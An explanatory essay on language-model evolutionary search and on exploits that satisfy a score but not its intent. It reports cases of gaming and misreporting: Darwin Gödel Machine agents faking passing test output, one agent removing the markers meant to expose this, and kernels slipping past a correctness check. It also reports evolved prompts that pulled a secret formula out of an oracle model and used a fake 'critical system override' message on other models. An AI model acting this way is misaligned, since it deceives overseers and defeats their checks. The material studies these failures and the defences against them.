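The most famous result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications of pairs of numbers by the ordinary method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that needs seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. For 56 years, nobody found a method for ordinary numbers that needed fewer than 49 and could also be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48, for matrices of complex numbers.

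Any such method corresponds to a way of writing a fixed three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simple tables, one for each multiplication. The starting program used gradient descent to search for short sums, and evolution kept gradient descent but improved the procedure around it. In one example, Novikov and colleagues trace a successful version through 15 mutations, which changed the optimiser and added random noise and a penalty for entries far from whole or half numbers. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points, rounded the entries to make the answer exact, and recorded the shortest sum and how often the program reached it.

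Each application of the method reduces the number of multiplications by about 2 per cent. Multiplying 4,096 × 4,096 matrices requires six levels, so the total is 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, or about 12 per cent fewer. The original version was of no practical use for real numbers because it relies on complex multiplications, each of which takes at least three real ones. About a month later, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications that avoids complex numbers.

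AlphaEvolve also improved the record for 13 other matrix formats. For example, its method for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 6 matrix took 90 multiplications instead of 93. For two 3 × 3 matrices, it only matched the known record of 23.

On more than 50 other open problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Some improvements were tiny, such as a drop from 0.380926 to 0.380924 in the bound for a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets. Others were larger, such as a reduction from 4.000 to 3.942 in the side length of a hexagon that has to hold a number of smaller hexagons.

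Georgiev and colleagues later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They, too, report that it rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. They also scored some programs on many sizes of the same problem, to encourage general formulas. For one problem, about the smallest sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second Google system, Deep Think, derived a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, put the proof into a form that a computer can check. AlphaEvolve sometimes did poorly when the score did not improve gradually towards the answer, a weakness it shares with simple evolutionary algorithms on needle-in-a-haystack problems.

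Other researchers soon matched or passed some of AlphaEvolve's records without using Google's search method. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports that ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system, packed 26 circles with radii totaling 2.63598 into a unit square, against AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. On a problem from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method they tried then reached 0.3482. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system and claims that it matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

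### Results in computing

Google first used AlphaEvolve on four parts of its own computing systems: job scheduling in data centres, the code for multiplying matrices on its chips, the circuits of those chips, and a central calculation in language models. Google said that the new scheduling rule recovers 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing resources every day and that faster matrix code cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent.

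Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a summary of the first year, adds that:

- new rules for reorganising stored data in the Spanner database reduced the amount written per request by 20 per cent
- ideas for compilers reduced the storage that software needs by nearly 9 per cent
- the system found better rules for managing a cache in two days, after earlier work by people had taken months
- a neural network for planning electricity grids found workable solutions in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent.

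These are Google's own figures, and the summary doesn't compare them with what the same engineers could have done using the same language model without evolution. The figures are good evidence that the results are useful, since Google has put several of them into production, but weak evidence of how much the evolutionary method contributed.

Accounts differ widely on how much work users must do. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer the system towards valid solutions. Mathematical problems often come with an exact definition of success, and Georgiev's group had several problems of the same kind, so their experience may not carry over to other fields.

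AlphaEvolve has been generally available on Google Cloud since July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), and several similar systems are open source. People can also misuse this kind of search, because it improves whatever the evaluator rewards.

### Fewer calls, and prompts as genomes

Since the language model is the main expense, much of the later work has focused on getting more from each call. ShinkaEvolve, which the company Sakana AI released in September 2025, discards a proposed program without testing it if it is too similar to one already in the archive. It also sends more calls to the language models whose edits have recently raised the score, while still using the others occasionally. According to Gideoni and colleagues, Sakana's run on the circle problem took 150 generations and cost about $12.

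A cheaper model can be better value than a stronger one. Georgiev and colleagues compared two models on an easy problem. The cheaper model cost about a fifteenth as much per unit of input and a thirtieth as much per unit of output. It needed about twice as many calls, but its total cost was still roughly a tenth of the stronger model's. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that mixed in a weaker model sometimes beat runs that used only the strongest, possibly because the weaker model added variety.

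*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) requests several different children in one call, so the long prompt is sent only once. It starts with five children per call. If three calls in a row on an island add nothing to that island's archive, it requests two more per call, up to seven. If all three succeed, it requests two fewer. In *LoongFlow*, Wan, Dai and colleagues (2025) instead split each mutation into a written plan, the code and a summary of what went wrong, which later plans can use. They claim up to 60 per cent better efficiency than ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve.

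GEPA, also from 2025, evolves prompts instead of programs. Its genome is the text that tells a language model how to do a task. The system tries a prompt on some examples, then a language model reads the record of what happened, explains in writing what went wrong and revises the prompt. GEPA keeps any prompt that is the best on at least one example, even if its average score is poor, so a prompt that handles one unusual case well can still be a parent of new prompts. The GEPA paper reports beating the reinforcement learning method GRPO by up to 20 per cent with as little as one thirty-fifth of the trial runs. A written explanation of a failure contains much more information than a single reward, so it is plausible that GEPA needs fewer runs. However, GEPA does not change the model's weights, so it can only bring out abilities that the model already has.

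The newest system, *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, October 2026), lets the model investigate before it submits anything. Each island belongs to an agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps and keeps a record of its earlier attempts. Between official evaluations, the agent can write and run up to ten experiments. One task was to pack items of size 20 to 100 into bins of size 150 as they arrived. An agent generated 400 test sequences and found that 58 per cent of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. It used this to derive a rule that avoids leaving such gaps. Its first submission reduced the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.55 to 5.39 per cent.

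Peng and colleagues ran the same system with the experiments switched off, and also ran OpenEvolve. With three different language models and five runs each, the average excess on the hidden tests was:

| Language model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.42% | 5.54% | 5.74% |
| GLM | 4.46% | 6.30% | 5.54% |
| Qwen | 3.70% | 5.98% | 6.13% |

The experiments clearly improved the results. The two versions without them did not differ significantly from each other, although one had a persistent agent and the other generated each program in a single request. In a second test, the system recovered the equations behind eleven of twelve datasets, compared with six without experiments, though each method had only one run per equation. Most islands stopped after 2 to 21 submissions, so much of the improvement happened during the agents' own experiments,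 before there were submissions to select from.

### Agents that edit their own code

In the systems described so far, evolution changes a program or prompt while the machinery that proposes the changes stays mostly the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published in May 2025, evolves that machinery. Its genome is the code of a coding agent, the program through which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits software. The agent can edit this code because it is also software.

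The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. For real software, such proofs are practically impossible. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test:

```
pick an agent from the archive
let a language model read the record of a task the agent failed
    and suggest an improvement
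have the agent make that improvement to a copy of its own code
test the new agent on coding tasks
if it works and can still edit code, add it to the archive
```

The archive also keeps agents that do worse than their parents. Agents with high scores or few children so far are more likely to be chosen as parents, but any agent in the archive can be chosen. This preserves changes that help only later, and the best agent's ancestors included versions that scored lower than their own parents.

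The first agent had one tool for running commands and one for editing files. Over 80 rounds, its descendants became able to view part of a file, replace single passages instead of whole files, and produce several solutions and choose among them. The share of solved tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. These gains are now mainly of historical interest, because SWE-bench Verified is no longer regarded as a good measure of coding ability and newer language models score far higher with simple tools.

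The comparisons within the study are more informative. Zhang and colleagues tried one version that kept no archive and always modified the latest agent, and another in which the original agent made all the changes. Both did worse than the full system, so it mattered that the system kept an archive and that better agents made the later changes. The underlying language model never changed, which limits how far the agents could improve. People also controlled the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

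The developers also found agents that had faked evidence of testing. When an agent was supposed to run tests on its code, the language model instead wrote text that looked like the testing tool's output and showed that all tests had passed, although none had run. This text became part of the agent's working record, so the agent later treated the code as tested.

The researchers then tried to get the system to fix this fault itself. They added markers to the record of real tool use so that a program could detect invented output, and they scored agents on avoiding it. Some agents found real improvements, but one got a perfect score by removing the markers, which the instructions had forbidden. The detector then found no invented output, although the agent was still producing it. The researchers noticed this because the archive preserved every change to the code.

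The two episodes have different causes. Language models can produce a plausible test report without any evolution, because such reports often follow code in their training data. The removal of the markers was a mutation that the fitness function rewarded. Neither episode shows that the agent meant to deceive anyone, but anyone who looked only at the results in either case would have believed something false.

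### How much of the credit belongs to evolution

A system like AlphaEvolve combines a language model, an evaluator, a human formulation of the problem and an evolutionary search, so a record score doesn't show which of them was responsible. Gideoni and colleagues tested how much the search contributes by removing most of it. Their first baseline asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Their second works in batches, showing the model a random selection of programs from the previous batch that ran without errors and asking for new ones. Programs in the second baseline still vary and have descendants, but those with high scores are not preferred as parents.

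They tried both baselines and ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Some of the results were:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
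| Heilbronn triangles (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Across all nine problems, the batch method beat ShinkaEvolve on four, tied on two and lost on three. Independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much larger. On ten problems from programming contests, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine learning competitions, the batch method beat a specialised evolutionary system on six, but independent programs did so on only two.

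Small changes in the set-up had larger effects than the choice of search. ShinkaEvolve reached its record for packing circles in three out of three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one out of three without them. Rewriting the Fourier problem lowered its bound by 0.0039, while AlphaEvolve's search had lowered it by 0.0002. A comparison between systems that use different prompts may therefore reflect differences in the prompts.

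The study has weak points. It ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and results vary a lot between runs. The baselines used only the strongest Gemini model, while ShinkaEvolve also used cheaper models. On the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one, no method came close to 593 on a $20 budget, so the study gives little evidence of what selection adds in long runs on hard problems.

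An earlier test by AlphaEvolve's developers seems to conflict with this. When they gave the language model the same starting program every time, so that nothing could accumulate, results on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers got clearly worse. But the batch method does let the model build on earlier programs. The two findings are consistent if most of the benefit comes from building on earlier programs and less comes from choosing them by score. Gideoni and colleagues also cite a later study on computer-checked proofs, by George Tsoukalas and others, including several of AlphaEvolve's developers. It found a very simple system competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. Yudkowsky's doubt about classic genetic algorithms, that simpler techniques usually do as well, therefore seems to apply to many of these systems too.

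In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four systems, five language models and 16 tasks, and had a language model classify every edit. People who classified a sample of 200 edits without seeing the model's answers mostly agreed with it. The most common kind of edit changed numerical settings. Edits that brought in an external software library, made the program faster or changed its structure were more likely to raise the score, but they were much rarer.

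The best program in a run was typically only four to six generations from the starting one, so nearly all the other candidates contributed nothing to it. About 30 per cent of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted from an ancestor program, usually about five rounds before. This share grew during almost every run, which suggests that the systems were increasingly repeating earlier work, although restoring a deleted line can be useful.

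To test whether the breakthroughs depended on luck, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 cases where a run had reached a new best score and sent each prompt to a model ten more times. The replies almost never reproduced the original program, but they typically reached 76 per cent of its score. So a good prompt, including the programs the search has collected for it, leads fairly reliably to a good result, though the programs differ.

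They also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only their numerical settings, using a standard tuning method and 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one evolution found in the full run. In one case, evolution had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning reached 0.886. Evolution was still needed to produce the intermediate programs, but the results suggest stopping it earlier and making the fine adjustments with a method that needs fewer evaluations.

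A higher score did not always mean a better program. The programming contests have public tests, which guide the search, and private tests, which decide the final rating. Two of the four systems overfitted to the public tests on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's changes raised its public score but lowered its private rating by 1,610 points, while OpenEvolve's changes raised its private rating by 1,606.

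## Solutions that satisfy the score but not the intention

The contest program that lost 1,610 points had only overfitted to the public tests, but in other runs the winning candidate does nothing useful. An *exploit* is a candidate that scores highly in a way the designer did not intend.

### Why selection finds exploits

An evolutionary algorithm compares candidates only by their scores. If the score is distance travelled, a robot that walks five metres and one that falls over and slides five metres have the same chance of becoming parents. Which kind of robot comes to dominate the population depends on how easily mutation and crossover produce it and how early the score begins to reward it.

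Loopholes are often simpler than the intended solution and easier to reach through small improvements. Walking requires limbs, joints and a controller that moves them in the right order, and most half-finished versions don't move forward at all. A rigid tower that topples needs only height. Its centre lands about half its height away from where it started, so each small increase in height adds a little distance, and selection can keep favouring taller towers. Lehman and colleagues point out that, in general, exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler than achieving the outcome the designer wanted.

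They compare this with *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reading test scores give some indication of how well a school teaches, but they become less reliable once the school's budget depends on them, whereas in a genetic algorithm the measure is the target from the first generation.

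A milder form of the problem needs no loophole, only an imperfect score. Suppose that

score = true value + error

where the two parts are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. The two parts have the same distribution, so on average each supplies half of that, and the winner's true value is only about 2.3. If the error has variance σ² instead of 1, the true value's expected share of the winning score is 1/(1 + σ²).

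Selection is still worth doing here, because a random candidate has an average true value of 0 and even a perfect measurement would have given only 3.24. Testing more candidates raises both the true value of the best-scoring one and the amount by which its score overstates that value. The best of a million scores about 6.9 and has a true value of about 3.4.

This reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never happen. A bug in an evaluator behaves differently, because it can leave most scores untouched and add an enormous amount to a few. Statisticians say that such errors have *heavy tails*. One example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same variance of 1. An error above 6 then occurs about once in a thousand candidates, instead of once in a billion. A numerical calculation gives these averages for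 the winner:

| Candidates tested | Normal errors: score | True value | Heavy-tailed errors: score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 81 | 0.06 |

When the errors in the score have heavy tails, testing more candidates makes the winner worse. Among a million candidates, a few have errors so large that no realistic true value can outweigh them. Error alone then determines the winner, whose true value is close to that of a random candidate. Its score is still much higher than a smaller search would produce, so anyone who looked only at the score would think the larger search had gone far better.

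The calculation covers a single round of selection, but evolution repeats selection over many generations. Retesting and averaging help against random noise but not against exploits, because a candidate that uses an exploit gets the same undeserved score on every test and passes the exploit on to its offspring.

### Scores that measure the wrong thing

The collection by Lehman and colleagues has well-documented cases of wrong goals and of faulty evaluators.

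In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling the joints. On land, a creature's fitness was its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but at first he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed, so that its initial height no longer gave it an advantage.

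Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it sometimes produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, so a motionless tower would score nothing. Some of the new creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw that they were a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot, the block he was measuring, high into the air.

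The second formula removed the first loophole but created another. A third might have measured the height of the lowest block at each moment, but a tall pole could still score well by spinning to a horizontal position before it had fallen far. All its blocks would then be well above the ground, although it had hardly jumped.

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. A human programmer would hardly ever submit such a program, so the people who wrote the tests had not excluded it.

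In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, though they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the files when it ran, and because the scoring code gave full marks when it found no file, the deletion raised the scores of all the other candidates too. In a third case, the researchers limited processor time to stop runaway programs, and GenProg produced programs that used none because they slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions eventually produced proper repairs in all these cases.

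A solution can satisfy the score but not the intention because the score leaves something out. Christian Gagné and his co-workers evolved a lens system that was twice as good as two designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to limit the thickness.

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) distinguishes such exploits, usually called *reward hacking*, from *negative side effects*. A cleaning robot that earns points for each mess it removes may hack its reward by making new messes to remove, so the office never gets clean. If the robot does clean the office but breaks a vase on the way, it has reached the goal and caused a side effect. Both failures come from an incomplete score, but side effects are easier to overlook because the result the designer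 checks is correct.

### Evaluators that measure wrongly

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. Each aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the braking pressure on the drums. The fitness function rewarded stopping the aircraft with little stress on it, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a slow search, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

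He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. It stored the force on the aircraft as a number of limited size, and a number too large for its storage can roll over to zero. For instance, the largest whole number that fits in 16 bits is 65,535, and adding 1 gives 0. The evolved software produced a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero and therefore calculated zero stress. The fitness function was reasonable, so the simulator needed the fix, for example a check that rejects any run in which the force exceeds what the number format can hold.

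William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. The fitness function used the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and lower energy scored better. The genetic algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, which is physically impossible, but the physicists had never needed the model to handle that case. They changed the model to forbid it and ran the search again. The new arrangements also had very low energy but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

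Their model was probably good enough for arrangements that a physicist would think of trying. An evolutionary search also tests the arrangements that nobody would try, and it keeps those on which the model is most wrong in the favourable direction. Other simulators failed in the same way:

| Task | Fault in the simulator | Exploit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim fast (Sims) | Small errors in calculating rapid movement added up | Creatures twitched small body parts and gained speed from nowhere | Sims corrected the physics |
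| Cross the ground (Nick Cheney and co-workers) | Creatures with fewer cells got longer, coarser time steps | Tiny bodies sank into the ground between steps, and the force that pushed them out drove them along | More damping, a larger minimum body, a new rule for time steps |
| Get round walls (the video game NERO) | A little-known bug in the game engine | Robots wiggled in a way that let them walk up vertical walls | The developers closed the loophole |

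An evaluator may also contain other people's software. In a 1997 university contest for a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by opening with a move very far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. In the old Atari game Q\*bert, an evolved player found a sequence of moves that kept the game from advancing past the first level while points accumulated, which raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Players had not found this bug in decades, and the game's original developers did not know of it.

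### Exploits written by language models

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on graphics processors. A kernel had to produce the same output as the original code, and its fitness was its speed-up over that code. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon tested the published kernels and found that one reported as faster was slower than the code it replaced. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory-handling fault in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let kernels avoid the check for correct output. The company strengthened the evaluator and revised its claims.

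The damage was large because the score rewarded speed. Once a kernel can avoid the correctness check, the fastest program is the one that calculates least, so the apparent speed-up has almost no upper limit. A company with a strong interest in sound results had published the numbers before anyone noticed the problem.

Georgiev and colleagues met the same problem, which they call the "cheating phenomenon", when they used AlphaEvolve in mathematics. In their first problem, they asked for a function that made a certain overlap with shifted copies of itself as large as possible. The evaluator used numerical approximations of the integrals in the score. Such methods usually evaluate the function at a limited number of points and are accurate only if it is smooth between them. If the points are 0.01 apart, a spike of height 100 at one point can add 1 to the estimated area, however thin the spike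 is. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that exploited the approximation and got impossibly high scores. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size, which rules out wild spikes. The same restriction worked well on related problems.

Checks for a condition that must hold everywhere can also miss violations. If a function must never be negative but the evaluator tests only certain points, the function can dip below zero between them and still pass. Exact checks exist for some of these problems, but they are slower. For one problem about the sign changes of a function, the researchers compared a fast verifier that used rounded decimal numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. A slow verifier gets through fewer candidates in the same computing time, so researchers are constantly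 tempted to search with the less reliable one.

Two of their experiments put a cheap language model inside the evaluator. In the first, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A correct answer earned 1,000 points. Each evaluation of the function at a chosen input deducted 1 point, and each simple question to an "oracle", a language model that had been given the function, deducted 10. Each candidate program was tested on about a hundred hidden functions, so only a very cheap model was affordable. The oracle had instructions never to reveal the function. After a while, the evolved programs phrased their questions in a way that sometimes made the oracle repeat the formula in its reply, as in "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". From then on, the best programs were those that extracted the formula fastest.

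The researchers restricted the oracle to "yes" and "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This closed the leak, but the cheap model often got hard questions wrong, so the score was still unreliable.

The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110, and three guards, played by language models, with different rules about lying. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that guarantees the $110 if the guards follow their rules. It earned only $83 on average, because the cheap models could not reliably answer questions about what they would say if asked something else. Clearer wording raised this to $94. Later versions exploited the simulation instead of solving the puzzle. The winning program's message said that a "critical system override" had suspended the guard's personality and that the guard must answer truthfully. This program earned the full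 $110 in every arrangement.

Here the evaluator scored a correct solution lower than an exploit. When that happens, selection favours the exploit even if the population already contains the correct solution.

Models trained by reinforcement learning show the same failure, since that method also strengthens whatever earns a high reward.

### How much the stories prove

Lehman and colleagues gathered their 90 submissions through the field's mailing lists. They published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection, with the researchers who had done the work as co-authors, so the accounts are mostly first-hand. They come from more than 50 researchers and many kinds of software, which is strong evidence that exploits are varied and that competent people fail to foresee them. The accounts cannot show how often exploits occur, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Some of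 the 32 are good solutions that surprised their makers rather than exploits, such as the robot that walked on its elbows.

People remember and submit their strangest results to the collection, which makes exploits look more common than they are. But researchers normally report the final, successful version of an experiment and leave out the versions they had to repair, which makes exploits look rarer in the published literature. Lehman and colleagues think the gap between what people meant to select and what they selected is probably the most common source of surprise in the field. Lehman adds that nearly everyone who works in it has met the problem. Both are informed opinions. The collection proposes a survey of practitioners, which would be better evidence but would still miss the exploits that nobody noticed.

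One can reply that exploits do little harm and even help, because they reveal bugs with little effort. Feldt's failed landings exposed an overflow that would otherwise have stayed in the simulator, and his work contributed to a branch of software engineering that uses evolutionary search to find bugs. Sims corrected his physics and then got interesting creatures that moved by legitimate means. An impossible result can also make experts state a requirement they had always taken for granted.

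The reply is right about cases like these, but they share two conditions. The candidates ran in a closed simulation, so a failure wasted only time, and someone who could tell that the winner was wrong looked at it. When Marc Schoenauer and his co-workers evolved maps of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, the maps scored very well on a standard criterion in geology. An expert then saw that they showed chaotic piles of angular rocks, which nobody with any experience of seismic data would accept. Without that expert, the team would have had no reason to doubt the maps.

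The known exploits also tend to be the ones with implausibly good results. Feldt became suspicious because his solutions came early and were nearly perfect, and Krcah's creatures had improved almost tenfold. An exploit that raised a score by 5 per cent would look like ordinary progress, and we can't tell from the collection how many such exploits researchers have published as results. Lehman mentions evolved programs that decide who is creditworthy. Such a program may raise its accuracy by relying on a trait such as race, and the score would show only that accuracy had gone up. I expect the bug-report argument to fail most often in cases like this, where the gain is modest and no one can see the fault by watching the candidate run.

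A surprising score can also be legitimate. Babak Hodjat once got a solution to a logic problem that seemed to have too few rules to work. The team expected a bug in the scoring, but when they tested the solution, it was correct on every possible input. It relied on the order in which the software applied the rules. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew the exact range of constants for which an inequality about polynomials held, and they asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it. Its results indicated a slightly larger range. The researchers had overlooked the consequences of one of their own conditions, and another mathematician later proved the corrected inequalities. Rejecting unexpected scores without investigating them would therefore discard some of the best results.

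### Remedies and their limits

**Patching the score** is the usual first response, and it works best when it removes the incentive completely. For packing hexagons into a larger hexagon, Georgiev and colleagues scored the size of the container plus a penalty for overlaps, and made the penalty large enough that no arrangement with overlaps could be even locally optimal. With too small a penalty, a slight overlap would have improved the score by allowing a smaller container.

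Such guarantees are possible in packing because overlap is the only way to cheat. Krcah and the physicists could patch only the fault they had just seen, and they could find the next gap only through another failure. That is acceptable in a simulator, but Lehman points out that a robot evolving in an office full of people needs a fitness function that is safe from its first version. He considers it unrealistic to list every bad outcome in advance, because people judge solutions using background knowledge that is hard to write into a formula.

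**Randomised tests** are effective against exploits that depend on a pattern in the test. Kai Olav Ellefsen and two colleagues evolved neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The test always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

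Random tests protect only against what the designer randomises. AlphaEvolve had to write a program for a tiling problem on grids of any size, but the evaluator used only grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. The best programs were optimal for all perfect squares but inconsistent for other sizes. Random tests also don't correct a wrong goal, because a tower that scores well by falling over can do the same on a random slope. In one experiment, organisms evolved to behave differently during tests than outside them.

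Keeping the tests hidden is a related measure. Peng and colleagues scored packing rules on 100 sequences of items that the language model was not shown, then tested the final rules on 100 new sequences and 20 standard ones. The second step matters because hidden tests still guide selection, so a rule that happens to suit the first 100 sequences will survive.

**A second, independent evaluator** reduces the error directly. In the example with normal errors, averaging the two evaluators' scores raises the winner's true value from 2.3 to about 2.6. The benefit is much greater against rare, large faults. If each evaluator has a fault that one candidate in a thousand can exploit, and the faults are unrelated, only about one candidate in a million can exploit both. The program should then use the lower of the two scores, because a single enormous error could still raise the average enough for a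 bad candidate to win.

A second simulator is a useful check only if it is unrelated to the first, because two copies of the same simulator share every bug, and two teams that use the same physics library may share most of them. For a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues calculated the area with a geometry library and also estimated it independently by sampling points and counting how many fell inside.

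The second evaluator also gives better protection if it runs only after the search has finished, because the candidates have not been selected to pass it. If it is part of the fitness function, the search selects for candidates that satisfy both evaluators, including any that fool both. For a problem about polynomials on a circle, the researchers searched with a coarse set of test points and then checked the results with a finer one. This protection weakens if a designer keeps rerunning the search until a result passes the final check, because the designer is then selecting on that check as well.

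**Auditing what a candidate can access** addresses exploits that interfere with the test. GenProg's file deletions would have done no damage if each candidate had run in a sandbox, a closed environment with its own copy of the data and no permission to change the originals. Candidates also have to be unable to alter any record of their behaviour. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent removed the markers that exposed faked tests.

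Letting a program read the evaluator's files can be as harmful as letting it change them. Peng and colleagues keep the evaluator and its hidden data out of the folder in which the language model runs its experiments. When a submitted program fails, the model receives the type and location of the error, but not the program's printed output or the full error report. Otherwise a program could print statistics about the hidden data, and the next version could use them. But their system relies on access rules and has no operating-system sandbox, so a program that broke those rules might still reach restricted files.

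## Evolved solutions that are hard to understand and test

An evolved solution can do what its designer wanted and pass every test, but still be risky because nobody knows what makes it work, so it is hard to predict when it will stop working. The classic case is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the 1990s.

### Thompson's circuit

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a chip whose circuits can be changed by software. It had a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each of which could compute a simple logical function and exchange signals with its four neighbours. The genome was the 1,800 bits of memory that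 configured a 10 × 10 corner of the grid.

The task is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the signal, but Thompson allowed neither. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, or about 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells could not time a signal this slow.

The genetic algorithm was conventional. It had a population of 50, one elite place, rank selection and one-point crossover, with an average of 2.7 mutations per genome. The evaluator was the chip itself. For each candidate, the equipment configured the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was:

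fitness = |k₁ × (total for 1 kHz) − k₂ × (total for 10 kHz)| / 10

Because of the absolute value, either tone could produce the high output. Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that only copied its input would score zero. With both constants at 1, such circuits were a local optimum where the search got stuck. Earlier experiments had failed because their score recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, which gave no credit for small improvements.

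Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first population produced 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied the input. At generation 2,550, Thompson writes, the output waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100.

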